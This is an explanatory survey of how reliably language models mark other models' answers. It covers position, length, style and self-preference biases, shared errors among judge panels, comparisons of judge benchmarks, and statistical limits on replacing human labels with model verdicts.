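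Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to conflict between the reference and the judge's beliefs, but one of their experiments suggests a more limited explanation. They took questions that a judge had answered incorrectly and used its wrong answer as the false reference. The judge marked about as well with the true reference as with the false one, although the true one contradicted its own answer. Judges therefore seem to depart from a reference mainly when it is absurd or when they are confident that it is wrong. They follow it on questions they can't answer reliably, where a reference is most needed.

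A correct reference can thus prevent two kinds of marking error. If the judge can't answer the question itself, the reference supplies the answer, but it has to come from a person, a document or a more capable model. If the judge can answer the question but marks wrongly because of the respondent's mistake, a solution it generated beforehand may be enough, as in the MT-Bench test. A reference doesn't help when a question has two right answers and the key lists only one. It also doesn't determine how many marks an incomplete answer deserves, which was much of GPT-4's task in LMExamQA.

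So the argument for model-written exams holds only with two additions. Strong models can mostly keep to questions they can answer, but the medical exam shows that their questions still need an independent check. Being able to answer a question makes good marking more likely but doesn't ensure it, so the examiner should also write its own answer before seeing anyone else's. For LMExamQA, this would have required 10,000 extra answers from GPT-4, a modest addition to the 80,000 or more that it marked.

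## Experiments on order, length, style and authorship

Even when given a correct reference answer, a judge can choose an answer for a reason unrelated to its content, such as its position in the prompt. Researchers can detect this without human votes or an answer key. They keep the quality of the answers fixed, change one other thing, and ask the judge again. If the judge prefers answer A, but prefers B after the two swap places, at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

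Some changed verdicts are due to chance, because a judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore send every original prompt twice and subtract the rate at which verdicts change on repetition. If a judge changed 12% of its verdicts after a swap and 4% on repetition, they would count 8 percentage points as bias.

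The experiment also fails if the change affects quality. Swapping the order of two answers changes neither answer, but padding or rewriting an answer may make it worse, and then a changed verdict may be correct.

### The order of the answers

For the order test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-3.5 answered each of the 80 opening questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders.

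| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

Part of Claude's bias came from the names the prompt gave the two answers, "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the answers, Claude's consistency rose to 56.2%, and it then favoured the second answer more often than the first.

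The test is severe because the two answers in each pair are very similar. Zheng and colleagues note that even people could not always tell them apart. A small preference for the first answer decides the verdict when the answers are almost equal, but not when one is much better. GPT-4's 65% consistency on this test therefore does not mean that it contradicted itself in 35% of ordinary comparisons.

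An order test can miss position bias if one answer is clearly better than the other. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges' verdicts vary, checked for position bias by comparing a stronger Gemini model with a weaker one. It acknowledges that the clear difference in quality could have hidden the bias, which earlier work found to be strongest when answers are close in quality.

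Adding three good sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%. Zheng and colleagues did not adopt them, partly because a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

Current judges vary widely in position bias. Norman and colleagues measured how far judges' choices departed from an even split between the two positions on ordinary MT-Bench pairs. The departure was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest after Qwen 3 8B's. GPT-4's results in the 2023 test correspond to about 12.5 points, so Gemini 2.5 Flash favored one position about as much on ordinary pairs as GPT-4 had on pairs of nearly identical answers.

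This measure can miss unstable judges. If a judge switched to the first answer in 20% of pairs and to the second in another 20%, the switches would cancel out and its departure would be zero.

A judge's bias on one task may also be a poor guide to its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from an even split by only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, its verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order in 142 comparisons, and it favoured the second summary much less strongly.

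In October 2026 Lukassen and colleagues ran a swap test on newer models, using 439 pairs from CALM, an existing set of bias tests. In the original data the better answer always came first, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have looked accurate. The researchers put the better answer second in half the pairs. Swapping the answers hardly changed the verdicts of the five general-purpose models from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but all eight decision models they tested changed verdicts.

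Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the five, had changed 29% of its verdicts when the order of the answers changed in Subramanian's test on JudgeBench, where it was run without reasoning. The two tests used different prompts and different kinds of pairs. CALM's pairs consist of a preferred and a rejected answer to an everyday request, while the answers in JudgeBench's pairs are similar in style and hard to tell apart. Current judges may therefore still have a position bias that shows only when they are unsure.

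Order can affect scores even when a judge marks one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that reordering the items in a marking rubric changed scores enough to affect rankings. GPT-oss 120B had the least bias on average, but reordering still changed its top-scoring answer for 21% to 38% of prompts. A judge with almost no average bias can therefore still give unstable scores to individual answers.

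### Length

To test whether judges prefer longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then inserted the new version above the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All three judges correctly called two identical answers a tie, but GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 usually missed repetition when the wording changed. GPT-4 was clearly better than the other two, although with only 23 answers its true failure rate could have been as high as about 25%.

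The padded answers contained nothing new, so a judge that preferred them was wrong. Results from ordinary pairs are harder to interpret because a longer answer is often more complete. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length between two answers and the judge's verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they conclude that the preference for length has become much weaker since 2023.

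Determining whether a judge is biased toward longer answers requires an experiment, because a correlation between length and the judge's preferences is not enough. An unbiased judge would still show a positive correlation if the better answers in the set tended to be longer, and a biased judge could show none if they tended to be shorter. The correlation also doesn't show how a judge would respond if a list in an answer were doubled. Xu and colleagues' results suggest some caution, since o1 usually chose the longer answer in pairs where the shorter one was supposed to win.

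A padding test also has to detect bias against long answers. CALM pads only the worse answer, so a judge that penalised padding would keep its original verdict and pass. Lukassen and colleagues therefore added a version that pads the better answer. But both answers in these pairs are correct and complete, and the better one is only clearer and more coherent. Padding makes it less clear, so a judge that then switches to the other answer might be right rather than biased.

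### Style and tone

Bai and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 preferred a particular writing style. They had ChatGPT rewrite Vicuna-13B's answers, keeping every point, adding no knowledge and staying close to the original length. Human annotators then picked 100 rewritten answers they considered as good as the originals. GPT-4 favoured ChatGPT's versions when it compared them with the originals.

Bard and Claude compared the same pairs and had different preferences. Combining the three judges' verdicts brought the result closer to an even split, which Bai and colleagues present as an argument for peer exams. The argument is fair when the judges have different biases, as they did here, but adding judges would not help if they all favored the same style.

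The experiment also does not prove that GPT-4 prefers ChatGPT's style in particular. The prompt asked ChatGPT for "more eloquent language", so GPT-4 may have preferred eloquent writing regardless of which model produced it. Having Vicuna or Claude do the same rewriting would have separated the two explanations. The comparison prompt did not allow ties, so even a very slight preference could decide every pair. Unlike a swap, this test relied solely on human judgment to establish that the two versions were equally good.

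Tone can have a much larger effect on some judges. Lukassen and colleagues used 150 science and mathematics questions, with versions of each answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%, so it chose the worse answer more often than not. A drop this large is hard to defend, even if an emotional tone could make a solution less clear, because both answers reached the correct result and the prompt asked for a judgment on six criteria such as accuracy and helpfulness.

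Lukassen and colleagues also added claims about the answers, such as that 90% of people preferred one of them. Several decision models favored the answer that most people supposedly preferred, or one that a famous model had supposedly written, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore the assistants' names. Decision models were more biased overall than the general-purpose models of 2026. But they cost about one thirty-seventh as much, so a user might still choose one after testing it for the biases that matter in the task.

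### Whether judges overrate their own answers

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a strong model that gives its own answers high marks may be right. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 judged than when people did, and Claude v1's was 25% higher when it judged itself. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from their data whether the models were biased towards their own answers. They saw no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

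One solution is to look only at cases where the judge's own answer is known to be wrong, so that it doesn't deserve to be preferred to a correct one. Several studies took verdicts for the judge's own wrong answer as proof of self-preference. However, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, regardless of who wrote the wrong one.

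They therefore added a control. For each question the judge had answered wrongly, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and asked the judge to compare that with the same correct answer. Only the extra support the judge gave its own wrong answer counts as self-preference. The table shows some of the MMLU results as the average probability the judge gave to the wrong answer. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

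| Judge | Its own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B supported its own wrong answers about a third of the time and other models' wrong answers just as often, so it judged these questions poorly but did not favour its own answers. The two larger models did favour their own answers, although their figures come from only 50 and 58 questions.

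Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured, but about a third remained for the larger models in the table. Most of the judges were from 2024 or earlier, so the exact share is weak evidence about current ones.

Some of the remainder could come from shared mistakes. A judge that believes option C is correct will support any answer that chooses C, including its own. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise, so shared mistakes probably don't explain most of the remainder.

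*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style altogether by having models judge text that none of them had written. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, 30 times each. The models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing who had made them.

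Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges. They left out two judges that gave most of their marks on each scale as one of two neighbouring scores. Before the adjustment, several judges seemed to favour themselves. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections among the best. GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower.

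The result shows that a raw comparison can be misleading, but it doesn't rule out self-preference in ordinary marking. A list of story elements may contain too little for a model to recognise its own work. A written answer also reflects the model's criteria for a good answer, and the model will probably apply the same criteria when it marks. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used outside judges to estimate quality, found that both the style of an answer and the judge's training affected self-preference.

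*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of medical answers, found self-preference in every judge. It compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank outside judges gave it. How harshly a judge marks does not affect its rankings. The two GPT judges overrated their own answers most, although those answers came only second and fourth overall. The outside judges are also models, so part of the gap may reflect real disagreement about what makes a good medical answer.

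In the same month, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better human work. The quality of the output evidently does not fully explain this preference. The models may have favored their own work specifically, preferred model-written work in general, or missed what made the human work better. Replacing each model's output with another model's, as Roytburg and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

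When a judge favors its own answers, the exam is unfair to its rivals whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding names can't stop a judge from preferring answers that match its own ideas, but excluding the marks it gives itself removes their direct effect on its score.

### Telling a judge who wrote the answer

Chae and colleagues also tested the effect of a label alone. They paired a judge's own selections with selections from another model that the judge had rated about the same. The judge then scored each selection three times labeled "your own selection" and three times labeled as coming from "another language model", so half the labels were false.

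Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as their own, and it made no difference whether the label was true. Compared with their earlier scores, six of the ten judges both raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work attributed to others. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised the scores of work labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of work attributed to others.

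The effect was smaller for written research proposals. The label "your own" raised their overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered their feasibility scores by about 0.1. Evaluations should therefore hide which answers the evaluator wrote. This is easy in an exam but harder when a model reviews its own earlier work in a conversation.

### Models from the same company

A judge may also favour models from the same company, which may share its training data and style. In Guo and colleagues' programming exam, the three OpenAI models gave one another's answers an average score of 79.94 out of 100 and other models' answers 70.94. The gap for the two DeepSeek models was only 0.85 points.

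Guo and colleagues concede that the OpenAI models may simply have written better programs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of judges, also treats adjusting for quality as essential when measuring family preference. The published averages allow a rough adjustment. Each model's overall average and the OpenAI judges' marks imply that the other five judges gave the OpenAI models' answers about 76.5 on average and the rest about 69.5.

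Judges from rival companies therefore also put the OpenAI models about 7 points ahead. That leaves about 2 of the 9 points as possible favouritism, which could easily be chance with five questions from each model. Quality also explains why DeepSeek's gap was so small, since its two models averaged 72.6, almost the same as the other six models' 73.0.

### Three ways of marking the same answers

Margalit and colleagues based their ranking on answers marked in random order with the models' names hidden. To test the effects of order and authorship, they repeated the marking once with the names visible and once with a fixed order. Showing the names raised some models' marks and lowered others', so reputation seems to have influenced the marking somewhat. In the fixed order, the model whose answers always came first scored 0.39 points higher than it did in random order, while the largest drop for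 any later position was 0.16 points.

Both rounds of marking used the same answers, so answer quality can't explain the 0.39-point difference. But one model held the first position throughout, and another might have gained more or less from it. Margalit and colleagues therefore don't present the figure as the general effect of coming first, which they could have measured by rotating the models through the positions.

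Most of the models also gave their own answers higher marks than their peers did, even with the names hidden, although for several the gap was close to zero or negative. This gap reflects both self-preference and the judge's overall severity. A lenient judge would have a positive gap even without self-preference, because it marks all answers generously.

### Advantage on one's own questions

A model might also do better on questions it wrote itself, because its questions tend to cover what it has learned. Measuring this requires a model to answer some of its own questions. People wrote the questions in MT-Bench, and JudgeBench took its questions from existing tests. GPT-4 wrote all the questions in LMExamQA but was not a respondent. In Guo and colleagues' exam, no model answered its own questions, which prevents an unfair advantage but also makes that advantage impossible to measure.

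In Margalit and colleagues' exam, every model answered the 35 questions it had written and the 385 written by other models. Excluding the marks they gave themselves, models scored an average of 0.039 points higher out of ten on their own questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on its own questions, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 points lower.

The average is more informative than the figures for single models, which also depend on how hard each model's questions were. Grok may have scored lower on its own questions because it wrote difficult ones, and Gemini may have written easy ones. These differences should largely cancel out in the average, because each question counts as the model's own for the one that wrote it and as another model's for the other 11.

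The average may still understate the advantage, because the models wrote many of the same questions. Six of them wrote the puzzle about the five widget machines, so for each of those models it counted once as its own question and five times as another model's. A better test would leave out questions that more than one model wrote.

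## Domains, models and failures compared

The table compares four model-written exams with four judge benchmarks. An evaluator counts as checked if researchers compared its verdicts with an outside standard, such as human marks or an answer key. For MT-Bench and JudgeBench, the table counts the evaluators that Norman and colleagues ran in 2026.

| Benchmark | Who writes the questions | Domains | Items | Evaluators checked | Respondents | Verdict treated as right |
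|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMExamQA | GPT-4 | 1,000 web-search categories | 10,000 questions | 1 | 8 | GPT-4's mark |
| Agents-as-Peers | The respondents | Facts, reasoning, current events, creative tasks, practical advice | 420 questions | 12, as a group | 12 | Average peer mark |
| MedEvalArena | The respondents | Medicine | 300 questions | 6, as a group | 6 | The writer's key, if a panel of models accepts the question |
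| Petri (first run) | A model, from short human instructions | Behaviour, such as deception | 111 instructions | None | 14 | The judge's score |
| MT-Bench | People | 8 categories, from writing to mathematics | 80 questions, about 3,000 votes | 21 | 6 | Human votes |
| Judge's Verdict | Existing question sets | Encyclopedia articles, technical support, company records | 1,994 answers | 54 | 4 | Three annotators with a reference answer |
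| JudgeBench | Existing tests | Knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding | 350 pairs | 21 | 1 | Answer key or test program |
| AgentJudgeBench | Generated automatically | Tool use in 15 business fields | 3,808 workflows | 6 | 5 | Stored solution |

The exams mostly cover more kinds of questions than the judge benchmarks, but researchers have checked few of the exams' evaluators. In LMExamQA, people marked 300 of about 80,000 answers. In Agents-as-Peers, one person marked about a tenth of the answers. The published results compare that person's marks with the average peer mark, so they don't show which of the 12 judges marked well.

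Judge benchmarks have tested dozens of evaluators, but on a narrower range of items than LMExamQA's. JudgeBench has no questions on household pests or cosmetic surgery, two of LMExamQA's topics, so a high JudgeBench score is weak evidence that a judge can mark answers on them. AgentJudgeBench covers many business fields, but every item requires a plan of tool calls. Labelled examples of behaviour are even scarcer. For instance, the check on Bloom's judge used 40 transcripts.

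Judge benchmarks also take their answers from few models, often old ones. All the answers in the original JudgeBench come from a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A benchmark with answers from only one model can't show whether a judge scores some models more generously than others, which matters most for a ranking.

### A false belief in each design

Suppose an examiner writes 100 questions, each with one right answer, and has the wrong answer to five of them. Respondent 1 answers 90 correctly, including those five. Respondent 2 answers 87 correctly and makes the same five mistakes as the examiner.

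The examiner gives Respondent 1 85 marks, because it rejects five correct answers, and Respondent 2 92 marks, because it accepts five wrong answers to the same questions. Respondent 1 should be 3 points ahead but finishes 7 points behind, even though the examiner judges 95% of each respondent's answers correctly. The order would still have reversed if the examiner had been wrong about only two of these questions, with marks of 88 and 89. Respondent 2 would also have come first, by 87 to 85, if it had given different wrong answers to all five.

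Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If a judge marks answers right or wrong with accuracy *r*, a model's average score can be too high or too low by up to 1 − *r*. The judge is therefore guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). At 95% accuracy, the required gap is 10 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and guaranteeing their order would require accuracy above 99%.

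They also show that a judge can completely reverse the order of models that are better than itself. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus another 5, and model B gets the same 80 right plus another 15. If the judge grades them against its own answers, it marks A right on 95 questions, because A shares 15 of its mistakes, and B right on only 85, because B shares 5.

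Real models don't fit this pattern so neatly, but the effect can still be large. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were correct, as the answer key for MMLU, and the ranking of the ten best models changed substantially.

A peer exam would correct the examiner's ranking if enough of the other judges had the five facts right. If the judges make no other mistakes, each one that has the facts right puts Respondent 1 ahead by 3 points, and each one that has them wrong puts it behind by 7. Averaging their marks gives the right order only if fewer than 30% of the judges have the facts wrong. A majority vote on each answer would work as long as fewer than half did.

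A small peer exam could easily fail, because the respondents are also judges. If the only participants were the examiner and the two respondents, both of Respondent 1's judges would hold the false beliefs, so Respondent 1 would score 85. Respondent 2 would get 92 from the examiner and 87 from Respondent 1, an average of 89.5.

Human voters would catch the error if they knew the facts or looked them up. If the false belief were a popular misconception, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, many voters might share it, and their votes would support the wrong mark. Researchers also tend to label only a sample. If they checked a random 20 of the 100 questions, they would miss all five false beliefs about 32% of the time.

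A full set of correctness labels would give the true scores, 90 and 87, if the labels came from a source independent of the examiner. A key that the examiner wrote would contain the same five errors. A separate benchmark such as JudgeBench would help only if its questions involved the same facts. Even then, an examiner that was right 95% of the time would match the best judges on JudgeBench. Researchers would have to count the errors for each respondent separately, because the overall figure wouldn't show that they favoured one respondent.

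### Which failures each design can reveal

The next table shows whether each design would reveal a failure in its ordinary form, without added experiments.

| Failure | One examiner | Peer exam | Preference labels | Correctness labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | No | If enough judges know better | If voters know better | Yes, on the topics covered |
| Being misled by the answer shown | No | If other judges are not misled | If voters are not misled | Yes, but not the cause |
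| Preference for an order or style | No | If the judges' preferences differ | Order only | Order; style if the pairs vary it |
| Self-preference | No | Partly | If the judge's own answers are included | Only with a control |
| Severity | No | Relative to the other judges | If people give marks | If the labels are marks |
| Invalid questions | No | If other models notice | Rarely | Rarely |
| Narrow choice of questions | No | By comparing the models' questions | No | No |
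| Departure from human taste | No | No | Yes | No |

The first column is the same throughout because an exam with one examiner produces only one set of marks, so there is nothing to compare them with. Bai and colleagues' human check on GPT-4 in effect added a small preference benchmark to the exam.

Correctness labels show that a judge accepted a wrong answer, but not whether the judge would have made the same mistake on its own or was misled by the answer. To find out, researchers have to ask the judge to solve the problem without seeing the answer, as in the mathematics test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*.

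Researchers can detect a judge's preference for an answer's position by swapping the answers, regardless of the labels. A preference for a style is harder to detect because voters may share it. JudgeBench hardly tests for it because Tan and colleagues took both answers in each pair from one model. A correctness benchmark can test for it by making the wrong answer more attractive. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs from the RM-Bench benchmark in which the right answer is plain and the wrong one is longer and more heavily formatted. Kimi K3 chose the right answer in 84% of these pairs, and Mistral Small in only 30%.

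Self-preference is hard to distinguish from general leniency in a peer exam, and from justified disagreement with the voters when human votes are the standard. When answers are labeled for correctness, a test for self-preference needs the control from Roytburg and colleagues, which uses another model's wrong answers.

Pairwise verdicts can't reveal how severe a judge is, because a harsh judge and a lenient one may choose the same winner every time. Researchers can detect severity when people and judges mark on the same scale, as long as they don't rely on correlation alone. A peer exam shows which judges are harsher than the rest, but not whether the whole group is too lenient.

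Judge benchmarks provide little evidence about invalid questions because the judge takes the question as given and has to choose between two answers, even if both are defensible. The panel in MedEvalArena rejected many questions, but it could not reject one whose flaw none of the models detected.

Judge benchmarks can't show whether a model would write too narrow a range of questions either, since the judge doesn't write any. In a peer exam, researchers can compare the models' question lists, which is how Margalit and colleagues found so many repeated puzzles. This comparison won't reveal a subject that every model neglects.

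### Errors that judges share

Peer exams work best when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong about 10% of answers and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and any two judges agree on 82% of answers. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the judges agree on everything. The less accurate panel looks better if agreement is the only evidence. For this reason, Margalit and colleagues treat agreement between judges as a measure of reliability, not as proof that the marks are valid.

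Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether shared mistakes affect marking. They used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro that make sense with or without answer options. Nine judge models marked 39 models' free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The multiple-choice versions provided a separate measure of each model's accuracy and of how similar its answers were to the judge's.

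Accurate models often agree simply because they are usually right, so the similarity measure has to correct for this. It uses the formula for kappa but defines chance agreement as the agreement expected between two models with the same accuracies and unrelated mistakes. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues also use the probability each model assigns to each option, so a near tie counts for less than a confident choice.

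If the 100 questions in the earlier example were yes-or-no questions, the examiner would agree with Respondent 1 on 85 and with Respondent 2 on 92. Chance agreement would be 86% for Respondent 1 and 83.3% for Respondent 2, which gives similarities of −0.07 and 0.52. The examiner overrates Respondent 2, which makes the same mistakes it does.

The real judges showed the same tendency. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct and only 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, though Llama was right more often on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84 across the judges. Much of this correlation reflects the models' accuracy, but after adjusting for accuracy it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for the nine judges.

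Goel and colleagues compare this to interviewers who favour candidates like themselves, but a judge can produce the same result without any such preference. If the judge marks each answer by comparing it with its own, a model's score is how often it agrees with the judge. Goel and colleagues also note that their evidence is a correlation. Testing for a causal effect would require making a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

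They also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group, leaving out models from the same developer. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the increase. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so this may not hold for current ones. If it does, a panel of today's best models gives fewer independent judgments than its size suggests, even if every member comes from a different company.

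Adding more judges also helps little when they have the same preferences. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, studied where people would prefer to see an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. In 258 conversations, they placed the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. One version labelled the advertisement as sponsored, and the other did not. People compared the positions in pairs on six questions, such as which version read more naturally and which they preferred overall.

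Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then tried to predict the 18,576 human judgments, choosing the first version, the second or a tie. Their accuracy on the test conversations was 44% to 48% with the label and 46% to 50% without it. Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, scored 40% with the label and 37% without it before training, and 51% and 56% after training on human judgments of other conversations. A majority vote of the eight large models was significantly less accurate than the trained model, both with and without the label.

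The judges' overall preferences suggest that voting didn't help because nearly all the judges shared the same tendency, which voting can't cancel. When the advertisement had no label, people liked it best late in the answer, but seven of the eight judges preferred it at the end. Ai and colleagues converted the choices into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions. The end scored 0.28 with people and 0.69 with Claude.

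The judges did not agree closely on individual comparisons, and the average kappa between pairs of judges was about 0.4. Low agreement doesn't mean a panel's errors will cancel out. Part of the disagreement was noise, because even the most consistent judge contradicted itself in about a quarter of comparisons when the order was reversed.

The comparison favours the trained model, which had seen how these annotators judged advertisements and how often they chose a tie. A fairer test would show the large models some of the same examples. The total of 18,576 also amounts to one human judgment for each question about each pair, so another annotator might have agreed with the judge in some of the cases counted as errors. Still, the experiment shows that a modest set of human labels can provide information about taste that eight strong models together lack.

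### The same judges on both kinds of label

Studies of preference labels and correctness labels usually test different judges with different prompts, so their results are hard to compare. Cao and colleagues ran the same 21 judges on 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 sources. Eleven sources have preference labels, nine from people and two from AI models. The other six are benchmarks with their own labels, including JudgeBench.

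The table shows how often five of the judges matched the labels in a test sample from three of the sources. The last column uses recent votes from Arena's website.

| Judge | JudgeBench | MT-Bench votes | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.5% | 72.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 88.3% | 50.6% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.4% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.9% | 73.6% | 62.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59.7% | 71.6% | 57.9% |

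Qwen3.5 122B scores far above Gemma 3 27B on JudgeBench but far below it on the MT-Bench votes. Across all 21 judges, the published scores on these two sources correlate at about −0.1, so a judge's result on one does not predict its result on the other.

This probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of label. Cao and colleagues left out pairs labelled as ties, but their scoring formula counts a judge's own tie as an error, along with any verdict their program couldn't read. With ties excluded, Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with the MT-Bench voters 79% to 85% of the time, so many of Qwen's errors here may have been ties. Judges' agreement with the Arena votes, by contrast, has a correlation of about 0.8 with their JudgeBench scores, although most of the judges are within ten points of one another on the Arena votes and spread over more than 40 points on JudgeBench.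 Judges that are better at finding the right answer seem to agree with Arena's voters slightly more often.

The two groups of sources overlap too. People may vote for an answer because it is correct, and some of the benchmarks also test whether an answer follows instructions or is safe.

*JudgeProfile* mainly investigates why judges disagree. Each judge chose the better of two answers and also compared them on 87 qualities, such as detail, warmth and factual accuracy. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the comparisons of individual qualities. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific. Cao and colleagues conclude that judges often see the same qualities in an answer but weigh them differently.

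The 86% figure includes only the comparisons, about 22% of the total, in which each judge gave the same definite answer in both orders. With a single order, agreement fell to 70%. Agreement was also lowest on some of the most important qualities. Judges that disagreed about the winner agreed on which answer had the more correct final result only 66% of the time, compared with 92% for which answer was more harmful. Judges may disagree about a workout plan because they have different priorities, but when they disagree about a mathematics problem, they often disagree about the facts.

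An experiment with the weights supports this distinction. For each source, Cao and colleagues kept a judge's comparisons of the 87 qualities and used some of the labels to learn how much each quality should count. On average, this raised agreement with the MT-Bench votes from 62% to 79%, though some of the gain probably came from always choosing a winner. On JudgeBench, the average fell by 2 points, and Kimi K3 dropped from 93.5% to 80.5%. New weights can bring a judge closer to a group's taste, but they can't add knowledge missing from the separate comparisons, and they may discard what a strong judge works out from the whole answer.

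### How many true labels a judge can save

Since judges make errors that other judges may share, researchers still need some labels from a trusted source. They can combine a small number of these true labels with a large number of cheap verdicts. The judge marks every answer, and the true labels show how far its marks are off on average:

estimated score = judge's average mark + average of (true mark − judge's mark) on the labelled answers

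In the earlier example, the examiner's average for Respondent 1 is 85%. If the labelled sample showed that its marks were 5 points too low, the corrected score would be 90%. The method removes the bias on average, but the labelled sample limits how precise the correction can be, even if the judge gives more verdicts.

Dorner and colleagues worked out how many true labels such a method could save. They assume right-or-wrong marks, a random sample of labelled answers and an estimate that is correct on average. Under these conditions, even with unlimited verdicts, the judge can multiply the value of the true labels by at most

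1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true marks for a given respondent. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, 100 true labels are worth at most 133.

The main result is that this factor can't exceed 2 if the judge's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the respondent's answers. In that case, a researcher who needed 1,000 true labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with one. The condition will often hold when an older model judges a newer, better one.

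This happens because a strong respondent makes few mistakes, so the judge's errors account for a large share of the answers it marks wrong. Suppose Respondent 3 answers 97 of the 100 questions correctly, including the five the examiner is mistaken about. The examiner marks eight answers wrong, but only three of them are actually wrong. The correlation is about 0.6, and the factor is 1.55.

The condition does not hold for Respondents 1 and 2, because the examiner's marks are right 95% of the time and the respondents' answers are right only 90% and 87% of the time. The factors for these respondents are 2.7 and 2.4, so a better judge saves more, but still not much. In general, if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the respondent, the limit for this method rises from 2 to 4.

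Dorner and colleagues also calculated the factor for real judges on MMLU and MT-Bench. With right-or-wrong verdicts, it stayed below 2 except when the strongest models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU it was often well below 2. Using the judge's probabilities instead of plain verdicts raised the factor somewhat, but not above 2 for the best respondents.

The limit doesn't apply where judging is much easier than answering, because a judge can then judge correctly more often than a stronger respondent answers correctly. Training a specialised judge can have the same effect if there is plenty of data. Supplying a reference answer may also help, but a trustworthy reference usually has to come from the same people or documents as the true labels. A reference saves work mainly when many respondents answer the same question, because it can be reused for all of them.
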